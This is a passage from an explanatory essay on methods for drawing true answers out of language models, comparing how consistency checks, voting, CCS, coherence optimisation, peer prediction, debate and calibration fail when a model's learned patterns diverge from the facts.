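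If the model gives 60% when asked about the claim directly, it has contradicted itself. Larger contradictions went with larger errors in every model, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The contradiction doesn't show which estimate is more accurate. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the calculated one was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

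The answers of the most coherent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, were inconsistent with each other by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but its average error was about four times as large. Some of that error was unavoidable, because many questions described the evidence in vague words such as "usually", but the result still shows that a model can be much more consistent than accurate.

### When the patterns and the facts come apart

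The unsupervised methods all depend on training having already linked the model's most prominent patterns to the facts. CCS works only if truth is the largest difference within its pairs, voting only if the right answer is the most common one, and coherence optimisation only if the true answers are the most probable combination. None of these scores creates that link. Argument can help a judge use it, but debate also depends on it when there is nothing to look up.

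*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) suggests when training produces such a tie. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would give each solution half the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the four main models gave the correct solution 59% of the probability. When every wrong solution followed the same false rule, it gave the correct one 49%.

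The effect was modest, and the three smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions. The correct solution was also slightly preferred over another kind of false rule, at 56%, so a consistent error doesn't always do as well as the truth. Krestnikov wanted to show that models prefer truth because it is easier to compress, but both experiments designed to test this turned out to measure something else. The main contrast still fits the other evidence. Lewis's false witnesses name different people, and wrong answers to mathematics problems vary. A popular saying is a false rule that many writers share, and there is little reason to expect training to filter it out.

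The methods fail in different ways when the property they look for is no longer linked to truth, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Voting on the bat question returns the myth, but the 60–40 split remains visible as a warning. Majority training removes this warning by making the model's answers more unanimous. CCS may return consistent labels for a different question, such as which party a statement suits, without any sign that the question has changed.

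Coherence optimisation and ICM can make mistakes hard to correct because false answers support one another. In the example where the myths go together, a search that starts from both myths starts with a set of answers that has a probability of 50%. Correcting only the goldfish answer lowers the probability to 10%, and correcting only the bat answer gives a set that no writer believes. Even correcting both at once lowers the probability to 40%.

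Peer prediction can penalise the one participant who knows the answer. Debate lets that participant object, but a judge who shares the misconception and can't look anything up may dismiss the objection. With calibration, a mistake worsens the score as soon as someone records the outcome.

The best way to improve a system therefore depends on what it lacks. Reynolds predicts that self-consistency should help most when a system lacks coherence, and retrieval when it lacks access to records. If a model has learned the zoology but answers unreliably, more samples or a consistency check may bring out that knowledge. If its texts contain only the saying, it needs outside evidence, such as a zoology book or direct observation of bats.
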